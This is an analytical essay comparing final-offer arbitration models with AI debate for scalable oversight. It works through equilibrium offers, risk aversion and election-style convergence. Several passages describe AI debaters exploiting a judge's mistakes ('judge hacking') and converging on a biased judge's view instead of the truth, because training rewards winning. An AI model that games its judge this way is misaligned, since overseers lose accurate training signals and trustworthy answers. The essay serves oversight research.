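# What final-offer arbitration teaches about judges choosing between adversarial AI proposals

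## What is final-offer arbitration, and how does it resemble AI debate?

In final-offer arbitration, each side in a dispute submits one proposal, and an arbitrator must choose one of the two, unchanged. In AI debate, a newer idea from AI safety research, two AI systems argue against each other, and a weaker judge, human or AI, decides which is right. In both procedures the judge chooses between rival proposals, and the designers hope that the risk of losing will restrain what the rivals propose. It is less clear whether that risk pushes them toward honest positions or only toward positions the judge will like. Arbitration scholars have worked on a closely related question since the 1960s.

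### Conventional arbitration and the fear of extreme demands

In arbitration, two sides who cannot agree hand their dispute to a third party, whose decision (the award) usually binds them. This section concerns disputes over the terms of a new agreement, such as next year's pay for a city's police. *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes* (Bloom, 1988) describes conventional arbitration, in which the arbitrator imposes whatever settlement he or she thinks fair. The settlement may fall between the two sides' final positions, but it doesn't have to.

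Critics say this freedom "chills" the bargaining that comes before. Suppose arbitrators split the difference. Geare (1988), in *Final offer arbitration and the State Sector Act*, imagines an employer who wants to cut staff from 320 to 250 and a union that wants to keep all 320. If the union demands 390, the midpoint is 320, which is what it wanted, and any concession it makes will cost it jobs.

Bloom's model has a milder version of the same incentive. The award is a weighted average of the settlement that the facts alone would suggest and the midpoint between the two offers:

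award = γ × (settlement on the facts) + (1 − γ) × (employer's offer + union's offer) / 2

If γ is 0.6, a union that asks for one more percentage point gets an extra 0.2 points, and the formula doesn't penalize the request. Bloom notes that if arbitrators behaved this way, the parties would make extreme offers and every dispute would end in arbitration. In practice, fewer than a third of bargaining cases went to arbitration, and the final offers were typically no more than a few percentage points apart.

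Geare calls the idea that arbitrators split the difference absurd for much the same reason. He and Bloom both offer another explanation, from the economist Henry Farber. The parties guess what the arbitrator will think fair and place their positions on either side of it, so the award falls in the middle even if the arbitrator ignores the offers. Someone who looks only at offers and awards can't easily tell this from mechanical compromise. Still, Bloom gives sensible reasons why an arbitrator might compromise. It looks fair to parties who may hire the arbitrator again, and it takes less work than weighing the facts. The offers may also contain information about what settlement would be workable.

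### Stevens's proposal

Carl Stevens, in *Is compulsory arbitration compatible with bargaining?* (1966), proposed to take away the arbitrator's power to compromise. He modeled his proposal on the strike. A strike hurts both sides, so the threat of one gives both a reason to concede, and a law that replaces strikes with arbitration removes that reason. Subbarao (1978), in *Final-Offer-Selection VS Last-Offer-by-Issue*, explains how Stevens meant to restore it. A party that lets the dispute reach the arbitrator may have to accept the opponent's entire proposal. The more uncertain the award, the more harm a party expects from disagreement, and the more it will concede to avoid it. Farber and Katz (1979), in *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain*, quote Stevens as saying that the parties would then have to "seek security in agreement".

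The same risk should lead parties who do reach arbitration to make more moderate offers. Say an employer offers a 3% rise, the union asks for 7%, and the arbitrator privately favours 5.5%. If the arbitrator picks the closer offer, the union gets 7%. Had the union asked for 9%, the employer's offer would have been closer, and the union would have got only 3%.

The 5.5% figure is the judge's ideal award, the settlement the arbitrator would impose if free to do so. The parties know only its probability distribution, whose standard deviation is the judge noise. Each side therefore has to weigh its chance of winning against what a win would be worth.

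How strongly this works depends on how much the parties dislike gambling, as Farber and Katz show. They ask how wide a range of settlements both sides would prefer to arbitration. If the two sides hold the same expectations, the width is

½ × σ² × (rₐ + r_b)

where σ is the standard deviation of the award they expect and rₐ and r_b measure each side's aversion to risk. Doubling the uncertainty makes the range four times as wide, provided that risk aversion dominates. If neither side minds risk, the range has zero width and uncertainty does nothing to encourage a settlement. Farber and Katz also doubt that final-offer arbitration always involves more uncertainty than the conventional kind, since the parties choose the offers and so influence their own odds. Later models even predicted that the two offers would stay well apart.

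Stevens's idea had precedents. Geare cites John Treble's finding that conciliation boards in several British industries used the procedure from 1860 on. It did not last long in most coalfields, and the opposition to it came from the arbitrators. Today Major League Baseball uses final-offer arbitration for salary disputes, several US states use it for police and firefighters who are not allowed to strike, and US federal law applies a version of it to some disputed medical bills.

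The rules vary for disputes that cover several issues. Subbarao contrasts Wisconsin, where the arbitrator had to choose one side's whole package, with Michigan, where the arbitrator could choose separately on each issue. *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2018) reports that Stevens worried the whole-package rule might leave the arbitrator with two extreme, unworkable proposals.

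### AI debate

Debate starts from a different problem, which researchers call scalable oversight: how people can reliably supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Developers train many AI systems by having people rate what a system does, then making the highly rated behaviour more common. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that people can judge some tasks they can't perform, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. On harder tasks they can't judge reliably either, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle for a person to notice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science, whose output even an expert would find very hard to judge directly.

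*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the proposed remedy as using a second superhuman system to point out the flaws in the first one's output. In the basic game of Irving and colleagues, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

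"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The judge considers only the line of argument that two strong opponents thought decisive, rather than every consideration about Alaska and Bali.

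AI debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, but leave testing it to experiments.

Debate mainly produces a training signal, so after training, developers can skip the argument and take the first answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind expect today's AI systems to supply the reward for training the next generation. In that case, an AI would judge most debates, while people design the rules and audit the results.

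Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer to the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) lets the judge question the consultant. Some recent studies replace the second debater with a critic, an AI that assesses the first AI's answer for the judge instead of proposing its own. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a critic to examine whether debate gives a weak judge a better basis for rewarding a stronger model. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a set-up in which the critic chooses whether to agree with the answer, and the judge then rules on that answer alone.

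### How far the comparison goes

No published work appears to have drawn the analogy between final-offer arbitration and AI debate. Irving and colleagues come close when they recommend studying legal argument, where experts explain details to judges and juries who lack their knowledge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) borrows from mediation instead. In its protocol, the AI models resolve their disagreement themselves, and the weak judge only verifies the consensus.

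| | Final-offer arbitration | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | One final offer from each side, often a number or a package of terms | One answer from each debater; with a critic, only one AI proposes an answer |
| Parties' goals | A favourable settlement | The judge's verdict |
| Judge | A neutral arbitrator, often experienced in such disputes | A human or AI weaker than the debaters |
| Evidence | Comparable pay, living costs, the employer's ability to pay | Arguments that the opponent can attack and the judge can sometimes check |
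| What is at stake | The pay or price itself | A reward in training, which shapes later behaviour |
| Correct answer | Usually none beyond a view of what is fair | Often one exists, though the judge does not know it |

The last row probably matters most. Nobody can look up the correct pay rise for a fire department, so arbitration theory uses the arbitrator's idea of fairness as its standard. When two AI systems debate whether a proof is valid, there is a correct answer, and the judge can get it wrong. Judge bias is a systematic gap between the centre of the judge's ideal awards and the correct answer, so the term applies only where a correct answer exists. Irving and colleagues also want to use debate for some questions that have no correct answer, such as whether to interview a job applicant.

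Debaters can also give the judge something to check. In a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, they can narrow their disagreement to a single inference that the judge can test. Standard models of final-offer arbitration leave this out. They assume that the arbitrator has a fixed ideal award and chooses the offer closer to it, whereas a debate is meant to change the judge's mind. Real arbitration hearings fall somewhere between these models and debate, since, according to Bloom, arbitrators often report that the quality of the advocacy influences them.

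A union in final-offer arbitration chooses its own offer. The debaters that Irving and colleagues propose likewise choose what to argue for, and may even choose the same answer. But in their experiments, the researchers assign one debater to be honest and the other to lie. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* includes both assigned and chosen positions. A debater assigned a wrong answer cannot respond to the risk of losing by proposing a better one. Experiments with assigned positions can therefore show whether a judge recognises the truth, but they provide little evidence about whether the procedure would move the parties' positions toward it.

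A union that wins with a modest offer gets only a modest rise, but an AI debater in training typically earns the same reward for any answer that wins. This largely removes the trade-off at the centre of Stevens's reasoning, between the chance of winning and how much a win brings. Farber and Katz expected unions and employers to learn arbitrators' habits through experience, and an AI system can gather that experience over thousands of training debates. It may also learn the judge's mistakes and win approval by exploiting them instead of by being right, which is called judge hacking.

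Debate also lacks the outcome that Stevens most wanted, a settlement before anyone reaches the arbitrator. Powers remarks that the best arbitration mechanism is the one people use least. Geare argues that final-offer arbitration, judged purely as a way of making decisions, is worse than the conventional kind, because a conventional arbitrator can choose either side's offer or a compromise, whichever is best, while a final-offer arbitrator can't choose a compromise. Supporters can reply that the procedure exists to frighten people into agreement. Developers who train AI systems on a judge's verdicts can't defend debate this way, because they need the verdicts to be right.

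### Three meanings of convergence

Supporters of final-offer arbitration say that it makes the two sides converge. On its own, "convergence" means that the two proposals move toward each other. People easily confuse this with movement toward the judge's expected view or toward the truth.

Suppose two AI systems estimate the cost of repairing a bridge. The true cost is $100 million, but the judge tends to believe figures around $70 million. The systems first propose $60 million and $80 million, then move to $69 million and $71 million. The gap between them has shrunk from $20 million to $2 million, and both are now within $1 million of the judge's expected view, but their average error is still $30 million.

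The proposals can also move closer to the judge's view while moving further from each other. If debaters begin at $90 million and $95 million and end at $65 million and $75 million, the gap between them doubles, and both end much closer to what the judge expects but further from the true cost. The gap also doubles if one debater stays at $60 million while the other goes from $80 million to $100 million, but the judge can now choose the correct answer, $100 million.

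If the judge had no bias, the judge's expected view would match the truth, so a debater who moved toward one would also move toward the other. A pay dispute usually has no separate truth to compare with the arbitrator's view, so research on arbitration has had little reason to distinguish the two. A finding that final-offer arbitration narrows the gap between offers is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a similar rule would make AI systems honest.

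The answers to many debate questions don't fall on a scale. For example, no answer is halfway between "Alaska" and "Bali", so two debaters can converge only by giving the same answer. If the judge already believes a false answer, they may well both give that one.

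## Do two sides who care about the outcome make moderate offers?

Stevens expected the risk of losing to push both sides toward moderate offers. Around 1980, economists modeled his argument mathematically and found that the risk does discourage extreme demands, but its effect weakens as the offers approach each other, so both sides stop well short of the middle. In the simplest case, the gap between their offers is about two and a half times the judge noise.

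### The standard model

Powers recounts that Henry Farber (*An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, 1980), Chatterjee (1981), and Brams and Merrill (*Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, 1983) independently built the standard model. The derivation below follows the compact version of Farber's model in Gibbons's *Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration* (1988).

Suppose a city takes a plot of land to build a road and has to compensate the owner. The city wants to pay as little as possible, and the owner wants to get as much as possible. The city offers an amount *a*, and the owner asks for a higher amount *b*. They submit their figures at the same time, so neither can react to the other.

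The judge has an ideal award, z, and picks whichever offer is closer to it. Neither party knows z, but they agree on how likely its various values are. F(x) is the probability that z lies below x, and the density f(x) measures how concentrated the probability is around x. Deck, Farmer and Zeng (2004), in *Amended Final Offer Arbitration is Promising*, suggest that the parties are uncertain about z because people's sense of fairness is fuzzy and because they may not know which arbitrator they will get. Both parties are also risk-neutral, which means they care only about the average award, so they value a coin flip between 90 and 110 the same as a certain 100.

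The city wins when z falls below the midpoint of the two offers, M = (a + b)/2. This happens with probability F(M), so the expected award is

a × F(M) + b × [1 − F(M)] = b − (b − a) × F(M)

The owner wants to make this as large as possible. Asking for one more dollar brings in an extra dollar whenever the owner wins, which has probability 1 − F(M). But it also raises the midpoint by fifty cents, which lowers the owner's chance of winning by about ½ f(M). Each win that the owner loses in this way costs the whole gap between the offers, b − a. The owner should stop raising its demand when the gain equals the cost:

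1 − F(M) = ½ (b − a) × f(M)

The city faces the same choice in reverse. If it offers one dollar less, it saves a dollar whenever it wins, but it wins less often:

F(M) = ½ (b − a) × f(M)

The right-hand sides are identical, so F(M) must equal 1 − F(M), and both must equal ½. The midpoint of the offers is therefore the median of the judge's ideal award, m, the value that z is equally likely to fall above or below. Putting ½ back into either equation gives the gap:

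b − a = 1 / f(m)

These two offers form a Nash equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own offer. The correct value of the land appears in neither equation, so even if both parties know it exactly, it influences their offers only by affecting what the judge is likely to think.

### Why the offers don't meet

Suppose the judge's ideal award follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the parties offer 95 and 105. If the owner asks for 106 instead, it gets one more point in about half of all cases, an average gain of 0.5 points. But its chance of winning falls by about two percentage points, and it gets 10 points less when it loses, so the average loss is about 0.2 points. The higher demand therefore raises the owner's expected award. When the offers are 25 points apart, the same fall in the chance of winning produces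 an average loss of about 0.5 points, which cancels the gain.

The two sides' own offers determine how much each can lose, although Stevens treats this danger as fixed. The worst outcome for either side is that the judge picks the other's offer, so as the offers get closer, each side has less to fear and less reason to concede more.

The gap between the two offers depends on the density at the median, which measures how likely the judge's view is to lie close to the middle. For a normal distribution, the gap is √(2π), or about 2.51, standard deviations. If every value between 0 and 100 is equally likely, the density is 1/100 everywhere, so the gap is 100 and the parties ask for 0 and 100. Stevens wanted to prevent this kind of demand, but two rational parties should make it if they know nothing about the judge's view except its limits. Brams and Merrill found that for most common distributions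 the offers are at least two standard deviations apart. One exception is the double exponential, which has a sharp peak and long tails and gives a gap of only 1.41 standard deviations.

The two equations identify offers that neither side would want to change slightly. A party might still gain by changing its offer a lot, so Brams and Merrill worked out conditions for both local and global equilibria. Suppose nine in ten arbitrators have ideal awards around 100, but the other tenth are badly mistaken and have ideal awards around 200, with a noise of 10 within each group. The equations then give offers of about 87 and 115 and an average award of about 101. But if the city offers 87, the owner can ask for 280. The owner will win less than 10% of the time, yet the average award will rise to almost 106. No pair of fixed offers is stable here because there is a fairly small chance of a very mistaken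 judge. An AI judge with rare but large errors would give any party that cared about the size of the award the same reason to make an extreme offer.

Both sides can also make extreme offers when judges fall into two camps. Deck and colleagues consider an arbitrator who thinks that one side deserves either 25 or 75 out of 100, with equal probability. If offers must stay between 0 and 100, both sides ask for everything. Against an opponent who asks for 100, any offer below 50 wins only when the arbitrator favours 25, so making a more generous offer within that range doesn't improve the chance of winning. Without those limits, no pair of fixed offers is stable, according to a 1994 analysis by Kilgour that Deck and colleagues cite. Each side makes more extreme offers until the other can move back toward the middle and win whichever value the arbitrator favours.

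### A worked example

Suppose the land is worth 100, in thousands of dollars, and the judge's estimates are unbiased and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The gap between the offers is then 25.1, so the city offers about 87.5 and the owner asks for about 112.5. Each side wins half the time, so the average award equals the true value of 100. But the judge must pick one of the two offers, so every award is off by about 12.5, and about 79% of the time the judge would have preferred a figure between them.

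The standard deviation of the award is therefore about 12.5, compared with 10 if the judge had decided freely, so forcing a choice makes the result about a quarter more variable. The average miss increases by more, from 8.0 when the judge decides freely to 12.5 under final offers.

If the noise doubles to 20, the gap also doubles, and the offers are about 75 and 125. If the noise goes back to 10 but the judge has a bias of 15 in the owner's favour, the ideal awards centre on 115, and so do the offers, at about 102.5 and 127.5. The gap is again about 25, but both offers are above the correct value.

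The table compares these cases and one more, in which the city offers exactly what the land is worth. "Typical error" is the root-mean-square distance from 100, which is the square root of the average squared error.

| Case | City's offer | Owner's offer | Average award | Typical error, final offers | Typical error, free judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise 10, no bias | 87.5 | 112.5 | 100 | 12.5 | 10 |
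| Noise 20, no bias | 75 | 125 | 100 | 25 | 20 |
| Noise 10, bias 15 | 102.5 | 127.5 | 115 | 19.5 | 18 |
| Noise 10, no bias, honest city | 100 | 115 | 103.4 | 7.1 | 10 |

The free judge does better in the first three rows. Kong, Silveira and Tang, in *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, find the same ranking in real pay disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire officers. They estimate that conventional arbitration produced awards closer to the ideal, even though final offers gave the arbitrator more precise information about the case. The standard model leaves out this advantage of final offers because its judge learns nothing from them.

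### What honesty costs

The last row of the table deserves a closer look. The city, out of principle, offers 100. The owner then chooses b to maximise its expected gain over that figure:

(b − 100) × [1 − F((100 + b)/2)]

The other side's best reply to the city's honest offer of 100 is about 115. The city then wins about 77% of the time. When it loses, it pays 15 points too much, and it never pays less than 100 to make up for this. On average it pays 103.4, so honesty costs it about 3.4 points.

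The owner benefits even without knowing that the city is honest. If it makes its usual demand of 112.5, the average award is still about 103.3. Had the city offered 87.5, no demand by the owner could have pushed the average above 100. If the owner is honest too and asks for 100 instead of 115, it gives up the same 3.4 points.

The honest offer does make the result much more accurate, though. The typical error falls from 12.5 to 7.1, well below the free judge's 10, because the judge now has a correct option and chooses it most of the time. One honest party is therefore enough to make the forced choice more accurate than a free decision, but that party ends up worse off for its honesty, and the procedure gives it no reason to make an honest offer.

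The amount a side loses by being honest is proportional to the noise. It loses about 6.8 points when the noise is 20 and a third of a point when the noise is 1. If the judge is unbiased, making the judge more predictable reduces this loss but never turns it into a gain.

When the judge is biased, the side that the bias favours loses more by being honest. With the judge whose ideal awards centre on 115, the city's best offer was 102.5, so it loses only about 0.1 points by honestly offering 100. If the owner honestly asks for 100, it wins about 97% of the time but receives an average of 99.8, when it could have had 115.

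All of this assumes that the parties care about the size of the award. A party that cared only about being chosen would see winning 77% of the time as a great success.

### When the parties know what the judge thinks

In the earliest formal model, published by Vincent Crawford in 1979, both sides know the judge's ideal award exactly, so they both offer it. Ashenfelter and Bloom (1983), in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, explain that each side can always do better by holding out for the judge's preferred figure than by accepting anything worse. Suppose the judge favours 100. If the city offers 90, the owner can ask for 109 and be sure of winning. But the city could beat 109 by offering 92, and the owner could beat 92 by asking for 107. At least one side can do better by changing its offer unless both offer 100.

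This looks like what Stevens hoped for, and since arbitration costs money, the parties would probably settle without it. Ashenfelter and Bloom warn against crediting the system with encouraging bargaining, because the parties are only agreeing to a foregone conclusion to save the fees. Crawford (1982), in *Compulsory Arbitration, Arbitral Risk and Negotiated Settlements*, later showed under very general conditions that, without uncertainty about the arbitrator, restricting the arbitrator to the two final offers has the same effect on negotiated settlements as conventional arbitration.

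Being certain of the judge's view doesn't make the parties' offers accurate. If both parties know that a biased judge favours 115, both offer 115, even if they also know that the land is worth 100.

Parties can predict a judge's choice when they know the principle the judge applies. In *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration*, Yildiz analyses an arbitrator who chooses the offer with the larger product of the two sides' gains, a standard of fairness from the mathematician John Nash. When two parties divide a fixed sum, this arbitrator prefers the offer closer to an equal split. If the parties submit offers simultaneously, both propose the equal split, as in Crawford's model.

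The result changes if one side goes first and the other can accept. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of a settlement by 10%. If the first party claims 60%, the second can reply with an offer that gives the first 40%. That is just as close to an equal split, and Yildiz assumes that the arbitrator breaks ties in favour of the later offer, so the first party may as well accept it. The second party gets 60% one round later, worth 54% today, which is better than the 40% on the table. The first party does best by claiming about 52.6%, which leaves the second indifferent between accepting and replying. Yildiz proves that the two would also agree on this split if they could exchange offers forever, a problem that the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved in 1982. The final-offer rule therefore leads both sides to moderate positions without favouring either much, but it works only if the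 arbitrator's standard is fully known and depends only on what the parties stand to gain, so it could not be used to settle the cost of a bridge.

### Caution and overconfidence

Real unions and employers are rarely indifferent to risk, and a party that dislikes gambling has more to fear when the arbitrator must pick one side's offer. *A Comparison of Arbitration Procedures for Risk Averse Disputants* (Armstrong, 2004) models a pay dispute in which the arbitrator's ideal award is centred on $0 with a standard deviation of $100. Risk-neutral parties would offer about −$125 and +$125. The parties in the model are quite cautious, and each would give up about $19 to avoid a coin flip between gaining $63 and losing $63. They offer −$63 and +$63, so risk aversion halves the gap between the offers from about $250 to $126.

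The same caution makes a settlement easier. Both of Armstrong's parties would prefer any certain figure between −$19 and +$19 to going to arbitration. That range is $38 wide, while the offers are $126 apart, so the deals they negotiate should be much less extreme than the awards they get if they fail to agree.

When one side is more cautious than the other, the offers are no longer equally far from the judge's median. Wittman (1986), in *Final-Offer Arbitration*, proved that if one party becomes more risk-averse, both offers move away from what that party wants. It concedes more, and its opponent demands more in response. In the land dispute with an unbiased judge and a noise of 10, if the owner is as cautious, relative to the noise, as Armstrong's parties and the city remains risk-neutral, the city offers about 86 and the owner asks for only 102.5. The owner wins 72% of the time, but the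 average award falls to 97.8, and the owner would accept as little as 94.6 to avoid the gamble.

The 72% does not show that the judge favours the owner, or that the owner is in a strong position. Farber had already shown that negotiated settlements tend to go against the more risk-averse party. Kong and colleagues find something similar in New Jersey. They estimate that the unions' caution made them more likely to win and raised the average award in arbitrated cases, whereas in the simple calculation above caution lowers the average. Their model, unlike the simple one, lets the arbitrator learn from the offers. But in both calculations, the cautious side is worse off once the risk it bears is counted.

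Overconfidence, by contrast, pushes offers apart. Suppose the owner believes that the judge's ideal awards centre on 105, the city believes that they centre on 95, and each assumes that the other shares its belief. The owner then asks for about 117.5 and the city offers about 82.5, so the gap grows from 25 points to 35 even though the judge hasn't changed. The owner also expects to get 105 on average and the city expects to pay 95, so unless arbitration is expensive, they will find no settlement that both prefer to it. *The Chilling Effect of Optimism* (Dickinson, 2006) showed that this kind of optimism drives equilibrium offers apart, and in its laboratory experiments optimism also led to more divergent final positions and more disputes. Final-offer arbitration was meant to reduce the chilling effect on bargaining, but it can make that effect worse when the parties are optimistic.

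Cautious, realistic parties therefore suit Stevens's purpose best, but an AI system need not be either. A system that maximises its average reward is indifferent to risk, so the risk-neutral figures are the natural starting point for it.

### Judges who choose differently

The standard model assumes that the judge forms an opinion without regard to the offers and then picks the offer closer to it. But the parties' best offers can stay the same even if the offers influence the judge's opinion, as long as the influence doesn't change which offer the judge picks. Ashenfelter and Bloom consider an arbitrator whose opinion shifts part of the way toward the midpoint of the two offers. Such a shift never changes which offer is closer. If the arbitrator starts at 97 and the midpoint is 100, the opinion may move to 98 or 99, but it stays below 100, so the arbitrator still picks the city's offer.

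In conventional arbitration, the same habit encourages extreme offers, as Bloom noted. Armstrong shows that if the arbitrator gives any weight to the midpoint between the offers, the best offers move apart without limit, however risk-averse the parties are. The final-offer rule does moderate demands compared with that kind of arbitration, but if the arbitrator would ignore the offers anyway, there is no such incentive for the rule to correct.

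Judges may also treat the two sides unequally. Ashenfelter and Bloom allow for an arbitrator who picks the employer's offer only if it is closer to the ideal award by some factor. If the judge in the land dispute applies a factor of 1.5 against the city, and we solve for the best offers as before, the city moderates its offer to about 92, while the owner can be greedier and asks for about 118. In equilibrium the city wins 60% of the time, but the average award is 102.5, above the correct value. Someone who tested the judge's fairness by counting wins would wrongly conclude that the judge favours the city. Ashenfelter and Bloom propose a better test, which is to estimate how strongly each side's offer affects the arbitrator's choice and check whether the two effects are equal.

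Other rules could do more to bring the offers together. Rabow (1985), *Response to "Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration"*, disputes Brams and Merrill's conclusion that "divergence, rather than convergence, of equilibrium strategies is the norm". It argues that the procedure is very effective under a different model of the arbitrator, and suggests that arbitrators may have strategies for making it work. The objection is fair, because the proof that offers stay apart applies only to parties who face one particular kind of judge.

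Gibbons uses an example from conventional arbitration to show how much a judge's strategy could matter. Suppose an arbitrator splits the difference between reasonable offers but ignores or even punishes unreasonable ones. The parties might then always make reasonable offers, and an outsider would see only an arbitrator who mechanically splits the difference. The threat that keeps the offers reasonable would never appear in the records, because the arbitrator would never have to carry it out. Gibbons's own models assume that arbitrators can't commit to such a rule in advance, which he thinks is true of real arbitration. A developer who fixes an AI judge's instructions before training can commit to one much more easily, although the judge would still need a way to recognise an unreasonable offer.

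## What do the two sides propose if they only want to be chosen?

The city and the landowner care about winning only because it decides how much money changes hands, whereas an AI debater in training is rewarded for the win itself. This difference reverses the prediction about what the two sides propose. Parties who want only to be chosen will both propose the judge's median view, even if both know it is wrong.

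### What elections have to do with it

Economists answered this question for elections long before they modeled final-offer arbitration. In the election model, two candidates each commit to a position on a line, such as a tax rate, and each voter picks the closer candidate. If the candidates want only to win, both adopt the median voter's position, because if one stood anywhere else, the other could win by standing slightly nearer the median. *Power, ideology, and electoral competition* (Saporiti, 2010) traces this result to Harold Hotelling (1929) and Anthony Downs (1957). Randall Calvert (1985) showed that candidates who are unsure where the median voter stands converge on their shared estimate of that position.

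A judge who picks the closer offer plays the same role as the median voter. Suppose again that the judge's ideal awards centre on 100 with a noise of 10, and that the owner asks for 112.5. A city that cares about money offers 87.5 and wins half the time, but one that cares only about winning can offer 112 and win 89% of the time. If the owner also cares only about winning, it does best to reply by asking for slightly less than 112. The undercutting continues until both propose 100, where neither can improve on an even chance.

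*Candidate Motivation* (Wittman 1983) models candidates who care about policy as well as about winning. Someone who cares only about policy gains nothing by winning on the opponent's platform, so moving toward the centre makes winning worth less to them. According to Saporiti, later work found that candidates who care about policy still converge if they know what voters want, but stay apart if they don't. This matches the two results from arbitration. Crawford's parties know what the judge wants and make identical offers, while Farber's don't know and make different ones.

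Real politicians seem to care about both winning and policy. Saporiti cites a laboratory experiment by Rebecca Morton whose subjects put about 32% of the weight on winning and 68% on the resulting policy. McMurray (2022), in *Polarization and pandering in common-interest elections*, cites surveys from twelve US presidential elections in which 89% of Americans rated both major candidates as at least as extreme as themselves. An AI whose training rewards only winning the verdict may fit Downs's theory better than politicians do.

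### A party that wants both

The two cases are the ends of a scale. Let W be what being chosen is worth to a party, in the same units as the award. If W is 10, the owner would accept 10 points less for the land in return for having its own proposal picked. As before, *a* is the city's offer, *b* is the owner's demand, and M is their midpoint. The owner now maximises

a × F(M) + (b + W) × [1 − F(M)]

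Each win that the owner loses by asking for more now costs it W as well as the gap between the offers, and the same goes for the city. In both sides' conditions from the standard model, b − a + W therefore replaces b − a:

1 − F(M) = F(M) = ½ (b − a + W) × f(M)

The midpoint is still the judge's median, m, but the gap becomes

b − a = 1 / f(m) − W

Each point that a party would give up to be chosen (W) narrows the gap between the offers by one point. With a noise of 10 and W = 10, the gap is 15.1, so the offers are about 92.5 and 107.5. To check this, suppose the owner asks for one point more. The owner gains that point half the time, or 0.5 points on average. But the chance of winning falls by about two percentage points, and losing means giving up 25 points (the gap of 15 plus the W of 10). The average loss is therefore also 0.5 points, which cancels the gain.

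Once W reaches 1/f(m), here 25.1, both parties propose the median, m, and the gap is zero. A larger W doesn't make the offers cross, because each party would win less often and on worse terms if it moved past the median. Saporiti independently derives the same pattern for elections with uniform uncertainty, where the gap shrinks one for one as the value of office rises, until it reaches zero and stays there.

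The derivation assumes that both parties are risk-neutral, have the same W and hold the same beliefs about the judge. It also assumes that the distribution has no distant second peak. The earlier example violates this last assumption, because one arbitrator in ten is badly mistaken and favours figures around 200. According to the formula, the parties should converge once W reaches about 28, but a party could still profit by gambling on the mistaken arbitrator until W reached about 39. A party that cared only about winning would never take that gamble, because it would win less than a tenth of the time.

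The side that cares more about winning concedes more. Suppose being chosen is worth 20 points to the owner and nothing to the city. The city then offers about 86.4 and the owner asks for 104.3. The owner wins 68% of the time, but the average award falls to 98.6. Saporiti shows that a candidate who values office much more than the opponent does may cross to the opponent's side of the median, and suggests the 1997 British election as an example. Experts placed Labour at 5.35 on a 20-point economic scale in 1989 and at 10.3 in 1997, when they placed the Conservatives at 15.05. When the two sides value being chosen unequally, there is sometimes no stable pair of fixed positions.

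Training that rewards wins would probably strengthen the desire to win, since the party with more of that desire wins more often. But the advantage may be limited. *Political Motivations* (Callander, 2008) models elections in which candidates may want only office or may care about policy. In the model, those who want only office have an edge, but those who care about policy still win a significant share of elections.

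### Agreement on the wrong answer

As in the standard model, the formula does not include the land's true value of 100. The table shows the results for an unbiased judge and for one whose ideal awards centre on 115.

| Value of being chosen (W) | Gap | Offers, unbiased judge | Typical error | Offers, judge biased by 15 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.1 | 87.5 and 112.5 | 12.5 | 102.5 and 127.5 | 19.5 |
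| 10 | 15.1 | 92.5 and 107.5 | 7.5 | 107.5 and 122.5 | 16.8 |
| 25.1 or more | 0 | 100 and 100 | 0 | 115 and 115 | 15 |

When the two sides only want to be chosen, the award here is more accurate than if the judge decided freely. The parties know how the judge's opinions are distributed, so they aim at the median, which removes all of the noise. With an unbiased judge, the award is exactly right every time, while the same judge deciding freely would typically be off by 10. With the biased judge, the typical error is 15, compared with 18 if that judge decided freely.

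The bias remains in full, though, and it becomes harder to see. When the parties cared only about money, the biased judge could choose 102.5. Now both proposals are 115, so the judge has no better option. The two AIs would have agreed on 115 even if the land had been worth 80 or 140, but an observer might take agreement between two capable AIs as confirmation. Their agreement is evidence of what the judge tends to believe, and it supports the answer only as far as the judge is already reliable.

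Both parties will propose the median of the judge's possible valuations, not the average. A judge who usually undervalues land slightly but occasionally overvalues it enormously may be right on average, yet both parties will propose a figure that is too low.

A city that cared only about money lost almost nothing by being honest with this biased judge. But if an AI that cares only about winning proposes 100 to the same judge, its opponent can propose just over 100 and reduce the AI's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 7%.

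McMurray's model shows how candidates' desire to win can lead to a worse policy, even when voters are trying to find the best one. Suppose the best policy is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and the electorate is so large that it almost always picks the better of two platforms. Candidates who want the best policy, but have no information of their own, propose 25 and 75, and the winning platform is on average 12.5 away from the best policy. Candidates who care enough about winning both propose 50, which is on average 25 away. But McMurray also finds that centrists have only a small advantage when the electorate is this accurate, so candidates converge only if they care very strongly about winning.

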